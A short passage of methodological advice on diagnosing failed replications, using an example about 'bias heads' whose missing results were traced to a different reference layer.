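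If a replication fails, researchers should first run the original code and then introduce their changes one at a time, starting with the baseline and metric. For the bias heads, this showed that a different reference layer accounted for four of the seven missing heads. If the effect disappears only on fresh prompts of the same kind, selection is the likely cause. If it disappears even with the original code and data, the published result was probably a mistake.
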